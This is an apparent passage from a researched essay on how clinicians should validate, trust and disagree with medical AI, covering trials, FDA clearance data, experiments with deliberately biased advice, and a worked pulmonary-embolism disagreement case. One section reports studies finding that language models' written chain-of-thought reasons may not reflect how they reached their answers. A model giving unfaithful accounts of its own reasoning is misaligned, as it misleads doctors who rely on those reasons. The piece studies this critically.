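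But software changes more than drugs do. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends, and MASAI began in 2021 but its final results appeared in 2026. The Swedish team plans to keep the mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This would show whether a new version gives low scores to cancers, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores, which was part of what the trial measured.

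The usual objection that a model may do worse in a new hospital is also reasonable. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, which had outperformed specialists during development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the model could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. A widely used sepsis model also did much worse outside its developer's tests. A hospital should therefore test an AI system on its own patients before relying on it, which it does not have to do for aspirin. This difference between AI systems and drugs is one of degree, since London observes that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in drug trials.

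Unlike a tablet's chemical action, the benefit of AI advice also depends on the clinician's experience. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that their results depended on the radiologists who took part, and that less experienced readers elsewhere might do worse with the same software.

As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, a good average can conceal poor results in a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening finds 82% of cancers in most women but only 50% in a group that accounts for one cancer in twenty. The overall sensitivity would still be

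95% × 82% + 5% × 50% = 80%,

which looks much like the MASAI result. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density, so a problem of this kind is unlikely there. They could not check for differences between ethnic groups, because the trial did not collect the data. Many drug trials have similar gaps, but in AI they are very common. Of the 34 AI devices for which Abulibdeh and colleagues found a registered trial, only nine had any analysis by subgroup. Three of those covered race or ethnicity, and none covered language.

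### Most approved tools have no such trial

The comparison is least accurate for the evidence behind tools already on the market. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

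These numbers are probably too low. The researchers looked for trials through the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed unregistered studies and tests that companies kept private. Their strict definition of a patient outcome also does not mention interval cancers, so even a trial like MASAI might not have counted as one of the three.

Other reviews used different methods and also found little evidence from trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted six randomised trials for 691 devices. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices, 24% of which had no clinical performance study, and reports that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that only 8% of 717 devices had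 been tested with a human user. A radiologist deciding how much to rely on a tool needs results from such tests, because a score for the software alone does not measure how radiologists perform when they use it.

The cause is mainly regulatory. About 97% of AI devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to run a new trial, and the older product may never have had one. A new drug, by contrast, normally needs clinical trials that show it is safe and effective.

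Some AI tools don't need a trial as large as MASAI. Software that measures the size of an organ, for instance, may need little more than a check that its measurements are correct. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the untested ones should have had a trial. But a doctor who follows an AI recommendation because "the regulator approved it, just like a drug" is usually mistaken about what the approval involved. If 510(k) clearance counts as validation, the Validation View permits far too much. The View is plausible if validation requires evidence like MASAI's, but then it covers few of the tools now in use.

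### What a caregiver needs to know instead

A caregiver who cannot understand how a system works can still ask the following questions.

- **Which decision did researchers test?** MASAI supports using a score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. It does not support telling a woman with a score of 2 that she can skip her next appointment.
- **What happened to patients, and compared with what?** "No worse than two experienced radiologists" is a more useful result than "better than nothing".
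- **Did the study include people like this patient?** If it did not, or if nobody recorded the relevant facts about them, the average result may not apply to her.
- **What does this output mean here?** The positive predictive value among the patients she actually sees may differ from the one in the study.
- **Is this the version that researchers tested, and who is checking it now?** An update, a new scanner or a change in the patients can make an old result unreliable.
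- **How free were the users to disagree?** The radiologists in Malmö often overruled the software, so MASAI cannot justify an order to obey it.

Answering these questions requires no knowledge of neural networks, but a nurse on a night shift cannot research the answers herself. Her hospital has to find the answers before it installs the system and give them to her in a form she can use, much as a drug comes with a leaflet. A relative who consults a chatbot at home usually has no institution to do this for him.

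## Experiments in which doctors were shown wrong advice with explanations

Few AI tools have been tested in a trial like MASAI, so caregivers often have to judge each recommendation individually. Explanations should help, because a doctor who can see why software suggests pneumonia can accept the suggestion if the reason is good and reject it if not. Researchers can test this by giving doctors some wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and counting how often they follow it.

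### A model that used old age as a sign of pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment of this kind in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which need different treatments.

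Each clinician read nine case descriptions. Two came without any AI, to measure how well the clinicians did unaided (HealthDay, 2023). In most of the others, an AI model used the patient's chest X-ray to rate how likely each disease was. According to The Hospitalist, 226 randomly chosen clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the areas the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the rating.

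Some of the ratings came from models deliberately trained to be biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as the low bone density common at that age. A clinician who read the heat map correctly therefore had good reason to reject the advice.

Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis about 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed this.

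| Source of the advice | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The difference between the two results for the biased model could easily be due to chance. The heat maps may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

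Jabbour's own explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the heat map means. It is a lot to expect somebody who is trying to diagnose a patient to notice that a coloured patch covers bone and not the lung next to it, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model is using age as a shortcut.

The experiment used written cases, whereas clinicians who worked with a biased model for months might notice the pattern in its errors. The models were also worse than any a hospital would knowingly buy. But models do learn shortcuts by accident, as when the Mount Sinai model picked up traces of an X-ray machine, and heat maps are supposed to reveal such shortcuts.

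### Better average results do not mean that doctors catch errors

Later studies of explanations for medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), however, reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone, and that the improvement did not depend on their experience.

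An explanation can raise average accuracy by making doctors more willing to accept advice that is usually right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. Doctors reject 15% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, and make the correct diagnosis in half of the cases where they reject one. They will be right in 84 cases. If they reject only 5% after seeing explanations, they will be right in 88, but they will also accept 95% of the AI's mistakes instead of 85%.

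This may be good enough for a hospital that wants more correct diagnoses, but it is not evidence that the doctor will notice when the AI is wrong. Only experiments that report results separately for wrong advice, as Jabbour's did, can test that.

### Two objections to explaining a black box afterwards

Critics of post hoc explanations had predicted trouble before Jabbour's results appeared. Holm discusses two of their objections.

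Ghassemi and colleagues describe what they call the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not why. The doctor has to guess the reason, and since people tend to look for confirmation of what they already think, she will probably assume the model responded to whatever she finds suspicious there. Holm replies that developers can add text that names the feature. In Jabbour's experiment, a label reading "low bone density" would have been much harder to misread than a patch of colour.

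Babic and colleagues object that a post hoc explanation is only a plausible rationale and may have no causal connection to what the model did. They argue that it gives the doctor a false impression that she understands the model. Rudin goes further, saying that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself.

Holm answers that a simplified account of a neural network could leave out most of the detail and still help a doctor draw correct conclusions, just as the ideal gas law is useful despite its false assumptions. The law treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, but it still explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

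This is a good reply to Rudin, because it shows that an explanation can be inaccurate in some respects and still be useful. It is less helpful to a doctor with a heat map, because she doesn't know when the map is misleading in the way that physicists, after thorough testing, know that the gas law becomes unreliable at high pressures and low temperatures. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models. But then the Explanation View requires validating both the system and the explanation.

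In Jabbour's experiment, the clinicians did badly even though the heat maps pointed to the right place. So even a faithful explanation can fail because of the interpretability gap. Holm could fairly reply that these heat maps did not meet his condition, since they did not enable clinicians to understand the output. But then a hospital cannot satisfy the Explanation View just by buying a system with an explanation feature. It would also have to find out whether its staff understand the explanations.

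### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which leave the doctor less to work out than a heat map does, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Many current models generate step-by-step text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite several studies in which this text did not faithfully represent how the model had reached its answer. Some products also show users a summary by a smaller model instead of the original text. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons.

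That seems too strong for a doctor who can check the reasons. Suppose a model suggests that a patient is confused because her blood sodium is very low, and cites a result of 118. The doctor can look up the result. If it is correct, she has good reason to suspect low sodium, whether or not the number influenced the model's answer. But she cannot conclude that the model took everything else into account. The explanation could leave out that the patient hit her head yesterday and still read just as well.

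*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how written explanations affected the diagnoses of 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

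Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures do not show this benefit over a bare diagnosis. On this evidence, the reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept good advice. When the model was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning agreed with it in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for the bare diagnosis. When it was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the few sentences around it were accurate. The model, GPT-4, was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 cases instead of 15. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but was no longer significant in the cases where the model had done equally well in every format.

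In a smaller study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. They first gave their own diagnosis, and could change it after seeing ten suggestions from a model and again after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved their diagnoses, particularly those of doctors who were not blood specialists, but the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. When the correct disease was not among the ten suggestions, doctors rarely did better than they had alone, and reading the reasoning did not change this. This is only weak evidence that the model misled them, because the researchers counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, and a list without the right answer gives a doctor little chance to improve.

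Written reasons are riskier for people with no medical training. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained itself in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would help laypeople on average if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time, but laypeople would have no way of telling which answers to distrust.

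The physicians' accuracy stayed about the same even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced people can treat it as part of the evidence. Medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to accept wrong advice. A man who asks a chatbot about his mother's rash may find the explanation as clear as her doctor would, but he is therefore less able to use it to check the advice.

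The doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors received them early. The two findings are compatible, since early advice may influence doctors more whether it is right or wrong.

Telling caregivers how likely each output is to be correct would help them more directly. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) compares two models that make the same number of mistakes, only one of which reports lower confidence when it is about to make one. That model is more useful because a doctor knows which cases to check again. The research the paper reviews suggests that medical language models' stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right. Tang and Chen's own model reports much more accurate probabilities,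 but they have tested it only on existing datasets and do not claim that it is ready for clinical use.

### How strongly wrong advice influences experts

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when they have everything they need to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

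These figures show that a doctor can look straight at the relevant image and still accept the wrong answer. They do not measure how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. Automation bias also affects routine care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

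*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

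Doctors shown the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors were right in roughly 62% of those cases. They often resisted the wrong advice, but not often enough for a hospital to rely on them to correct it.

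Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any false information would have had the same effect. The trial cannot rule that out, because it compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, not with wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. The weakness it found may therefore not be specific to AI, and "automation bias" may be the wrong name for it. But if doctors are bad at spotting false information from any source, they will also be bad at spotting it from software, which is a problem for a hospital that relies on them to catch the software's mistakes. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would do better to ignore the model altogether.

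### Doctors who did not learn from their patients' recoveries

A doctor who cannot judge the software's reasons might still find out that it is wrong by watching what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians saw a label that an AI had supposedly given each patient, with no explanation.

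In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

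The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

The labels looked accurate because physicians followed them. A physician who gave the drug to the average share of each group would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the others. The second group did worse only because fewer of them received the drug. She could discover this only by comparing the treated patients in the two groups. The pneumonia records, in which asthma seemed to protect patients, could mislead for a similar reason.

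In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. They had left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and seen most of them recover, so they had plenty of evidence that the drug was unnecessary.

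Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had sensible reasons to follow the labels. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and they probably assumed that somebody had tested the AI. In ordinary practice, doctors also have a patient's history and their own medical knowledge. These reasons help explain why the physicians followed the labels, but they are a weaker explanation for why they misjudged the drug after 60 patients. Scepticism did not seem to protect them. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI less reliable, or who had a worse opinion of AI in general, gave out the drug in much the same pattern as the others.

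A hospital therefore cannot assume that its doctors will notice from experience when a system is wrong. Real patients are more varied than the ones in these experiments, and their results often arrive weeks later or go to somebody else. Someone has to collect the outcomes and compare patients who received the same treatment.

### The American rule on independent review

US law gives the clinician's ability to check a recommendation an important role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software does not count as a medical device, so a company can sell it without first going through the FDA. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

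- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, as opposed to patients or relatives.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the company does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

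The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, and how they tested it.

Jabbour's models analysed X-rays, so they would not have qualified for the exemption. Her results are only indirectly relevant to it, as evidence that people can look at the basis of a recommendation and still miss what is wrong with it. The Qazi and rare blood disease studies are closer to what the exemption covers, because their models worked from written cases. Restricting the exemption to professionals makes sense given the Columbia results, in which convincing explanations misled laypeople most.

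Doctors can realistically review the advice of simple software independently. If a program warns that an antibiotic interacts with a patient's blood thinner and links to the guideline, a doctor can check this in a minute. If a language model suggests a rare disease after processing 40 pages of notes, she may have to read all 40 pages to find what its explanation omits. Although both programs can show their reasons, only the first saves her time if she checks them properly.

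One of the FDA's assumptions about automation bias also looks doubtful. Its 2022 guidance held that clinicians were more likely to over-rely on software that gave a single answer than on software that gave a list of options, and treated single recommendations as outside the exemption. The 2026 version relaxes this where only one option is clinically appropriate. But in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when it came first on a list, at least twice as often as when it was the only diagnosis given. The model's errors differed between the two formats, which may explain some of the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

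The exemption would be easier to defend if companies had to show that independent review works. They could give clinicians both correct and deliberately wrong recommendations, as Jabbour did, and measure how many of the wrong ones the clinicians reject. If clinicians accept most of the wrong ones, they are relying primarily on the software, even if the company intended otherwise.

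## A blood clot in the lung: when the doctor and the AI disagree

Explanations do not reliably show doctors when an AI is wrong, so doctors need another way to decide what to do when it recommends something they would not have chosen. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests the existing proposals on an invented case.

A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The clot is small and in a small branch of the artery.

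Up to 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die. Doctors usually prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Very small clots may not need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily. The evidence on treating small clots is mixed, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

The hospital uses PE-TER, an imaginary AI system that recommends treatments for lung clots. Doctors there have relied on it for more than five years, and it performs about as well as they do. For this patient, it recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, who is experienced, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is worried about taking anticoagulants after bad experiences.

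### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Deference means replacing one's own answer with the system's. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that if an AI system is better than a doctor at reaching correct medical conclusions, she ought to align her conclusions with the system's. They were unhappy with this conclusion because they thought such deference would conflict with patient-centred medicine. They also accepted that practical know-how could sometimes excuse a doctor for not following the system.

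Grote and Berens (2020) discussed a dermatologist and an AI that disagree about a skin lesion with equal confidence. They thought it hard to say how much weight she should give the output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. But they added that since developers had probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts, "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice".

Pozzi and colleagues object that people often exaggerate how well AI performs, and that performance is only part of what matters. Dr Parker has talked to the patient and can explain her reasons, which she could not do if she simply adopted PE-TER's answer. The two arguments for deference do not fit her case well. Bjerring and Busch assume that the AI is better than the doctor, but PE-TER is only about as good. Grote and Berens discuss a diagnosis, but nobody disputes the diagnosis here.

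Many guidelines emphasise the doctor's power to overrule the AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association make similar demands. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules do not specify when doctors should use this power, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice. They give the example of a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in 2015, which seriously injured five people after a staff member overruled a computerised safety system. They admit they know of few documented cases like this in medicine.

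They also argue that overruling wastes what the AI could contribute. After seeing PE-TER's advice, for example, Dr Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which has a lower risk of bleeding. This objection is unfair, because the guidelines allow doctors to overrule an AI but don't require them to do so whenever they disagree. Dr Parker could still choose the short course. The complaint about vagueness is better, because knowing that she *may* overrule PE-TER does not help her decide whether she should.

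Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an AI's must get a second opinion from another doctor. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which they think a doctor and an AI cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this takes time, and that the second doctor may recommend yet another treatment. The delay matters less if the patient is stable and a colleague can be reached by phone. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that the rule treats agreement between the doctor and the AI as safe, although both can be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such mistaken agreement "false confirmation".

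### How often the AI is right when the two disagree

An AI that is right 90% of the time is not right in 90% of its disagreements with doctors. Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of cases.

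The doctor and the AI disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of these. A doctor who has no other information should side with the AI, but she will be wrong almost one time in three. If the two are equally accurate, as PE-TER and Dr Parker roughly are, each is right in half of their disagreements, so PE-TER's record is no reason for Dr Parker to prefer its answer to her own.

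In practice, errors are often correlated, because some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose. Suppose the doctor and the AI are both wrong in 6% of cases, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Then only the AI is right in 14% of cases and only the doctor in 4%, so the AI is right in 14/18, or 78%, of disagreements. But agreement is less reassuring, because when they agree, they are both wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 3% if their errors were independent.

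The same method shows when a second opinion helps. Suppose a second doctor is also right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the first doctor's and the AI's. When those two disagree, following the majority is then right 80% of the time, compared with 69% for always following the AI. However, doctors with similar training may make similar mistakes. If the second doctor always agreed with the first, the majority would always overrule the AI and be right in only 31% of disagreements. Following the majority therefore works best if the second doctor forms her view before she hears the first one's.

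Deferring also looks worse if the doctor knows something that the AI does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is true of 100 patients in every 1,000. One of them might have bled heavily on holiday last year, which is not in the record. For these patients the doctor is right 95% of the time and the AI 60%. To keep the overall figures at 80% and 90%, they must be right about 78% and 93% of the time for the other 900. If their errors are independent within each group, these are the results:

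| Patients | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about whom the doctor knows more | 41 | 3 | 38 |
| 900 others | 229 | 182 | 47 |
| All 1,000 | 270 | 185 | 85 |

A doctor who always defers to the AI is right in 185 of the 270 disagreements (69%). A doctor who defers except when she has extra information is right in 182 + 38 = 220 (81%). This is a good argument for following the AI by default and against requiring doctors to follow it.

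The argument assumes that the doctor can tell when she has information that matters. If she also overrules the AI in about 60 of the other 229 disagreements because she mistakenly thinks she has such information, she loses everything she gained.

### Does the AI's answer replace the doctor's reasons?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than they are to know about a subject. Pozzi and colleagues discuss Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives you a reason to believe something and a reason to disregard your other evidence about it. If PE-TER is such an authority, Dr Parker should set aside what she concluded from examining the patient.

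Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this position AI Preemptionism. The argument for it is that mixing your own judgement with the answer of a reliably better source will make you less accurate. Lange raises several objections. The AI may not have considered everything you know, but its good record can lead you to assume that it has. People who get their information through AI may find it hard to notice that they are trusting a bad system. And a doctor who discards her own reasons and gets none from the AI no longer understands why she holds her belief.

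Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output is a reason that the doctor adds to her own. She should still defer by default to a system that has proved better than human experts, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of these situations:

- The question is outside the area for which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
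- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Dr Parker can appeal to the last two. She is about as reliable as PE-TER, and the patient has told her things that may not be in its data. Lange also thinks few current systems would qualify as authorities.

When the doctor knows only the average accuracy figures, both views lead her to the AI's answer, since the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. They differ over how confident she should be. If the output replaces her own judgement, she should be 90% sure the AI is right. If she counts her own contrary judgement as evidence, she should be 69% sure. The difference hardly matters for a cheap blood test, but it could decide whether she recommends a dangerous operation.

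Others deny that medical AI is an epistemic authority. According to an argument published in 2026, doctors owe their authority to the scientific method that medicine uses to look for causes. AI systems find statistical correlations, so doctors should treat them as useful tools until medicine has worked out how to combine the two methods. This is a reasonable warning about systems like the pneumonia network, which found a correlation between asthma and fewer deaths but not the reason for it. It seems too strong as a general rule, because a randomised trial can show that following an AI's advice causes patients to do better even if the AI has found only correlations.

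### Why better accuracy does not settle the treatment

Even if Dr Parker knew exactly how dangerous the clot was, she would still have to decide whether the danger justified the drugs. A standard formula in medical decision-making shows what this depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the clot will cause serious trouble if she does not treat it. If it would have done so, treatment brings a net benefit *B*. If it would not, treatment does a net harm *H*, mainly through bleeding. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

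*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. In an invented example, the benefit is nine times the harm for a typical patient, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For someone who bleeds easily, the harm might be three times as great, which raises the threshold to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. If PE-TER and Dr Parker both estimate the risk from the clot at 15%, the typical patient should have the drugs, but the patient who bleeds easily should not.

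They could agree on every fact and still disagree about treatment, because one of them uses a threshold of 10% and the other 25%. A more accurate estimate of the risk would resolve this only if it fell below 10% or above 25%. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations are cautious, since PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed.

The calculation should also include the patient's priorities. Someone who fears another bleed more than a worsening clot has a higher threshold than someone with the opposite fear, and neither is mistaken. PE-TER cannot account for this unless somebody asks the patient and enters the answer.

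### A proposal without a protocol

When a doctor and an AI disagree, Pozzi and colleagues recommend finding out why. The AI and the doctor may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different risks. Depending on the cause, the doctor could collect more evidence, repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues do not think doctors always need to resolve a disagreement by deciding who is the authority. They also reject a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much.

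This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow when the system is opaque. The paper suggests that PE-TER recommended the full dose because it had worked best for other patients who were stable and "overall healthy". Dr Parker's patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. She should give the recommendation little weight if PE-TER ignored these facts, and more if it took them into account. Unless she can find out which it did, she won't know why they disagree.

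They also present the short course of anticoagulants as using both views. It may be the right treatment, but not because it lies between the two recommendations. A short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for little benefit if the clot is unlikely to cause trouble, and it may not be enough if the clot is likely to.

Pozzi and colleagues leave more explicit criteria for future research. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, likewise list which disagreements need resolving as an open question, along with whether to tell the patient about them. A doctor in an emergency department needs something more definite, and the calculations above suggest a procedure:

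1. Check whether the AI had the important facts. If it did not, add them and run it again, or discount its advice.
2. If the doctor and the AI agree about the risks but weigh them differently, let the patient's priorities decide.
3. If neither step explains the disagreement, follow whichever has the better record with similar patients, and ask a colleague for an independent opinion if there is time.

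Under this procedure, Dr Parker can justify monitoring. PE-TER's record is no better than hers, and the patient has a good reason to want to avoid the drugs. Dr Parker should still make sure that PE-TER had the bleeding history and that the patient understands what could happen if the clot grows.

### What clinicians in Nairobi did with the alerts

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI that comments on clinicians' decisions during real visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised year. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the clinicians' notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician has to read and acknowledge a red signal, but she can keep her original decision. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she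 would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

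The benefit seems to have depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as for clinicians who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors that month were only 4% lower with the tool, which could easily be chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff, and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 40% for those who could not.

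There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Also, when two physicians reviewed the same visit, they agreed about whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes for 9,347 patients whom 103 clinical officers treated with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to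 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which are in effect disagreements between the clinician and the AI.

| What the panel assessed | Result | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice | Mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
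| | Neutral | 4.0% |
| | Unsafe or inappropriate, at least somewhat | 4.2% |
| The clinician's response | Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| | Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| | Did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Whether that response was justified | Yes | 28.4% |
| | No | 71.6% |

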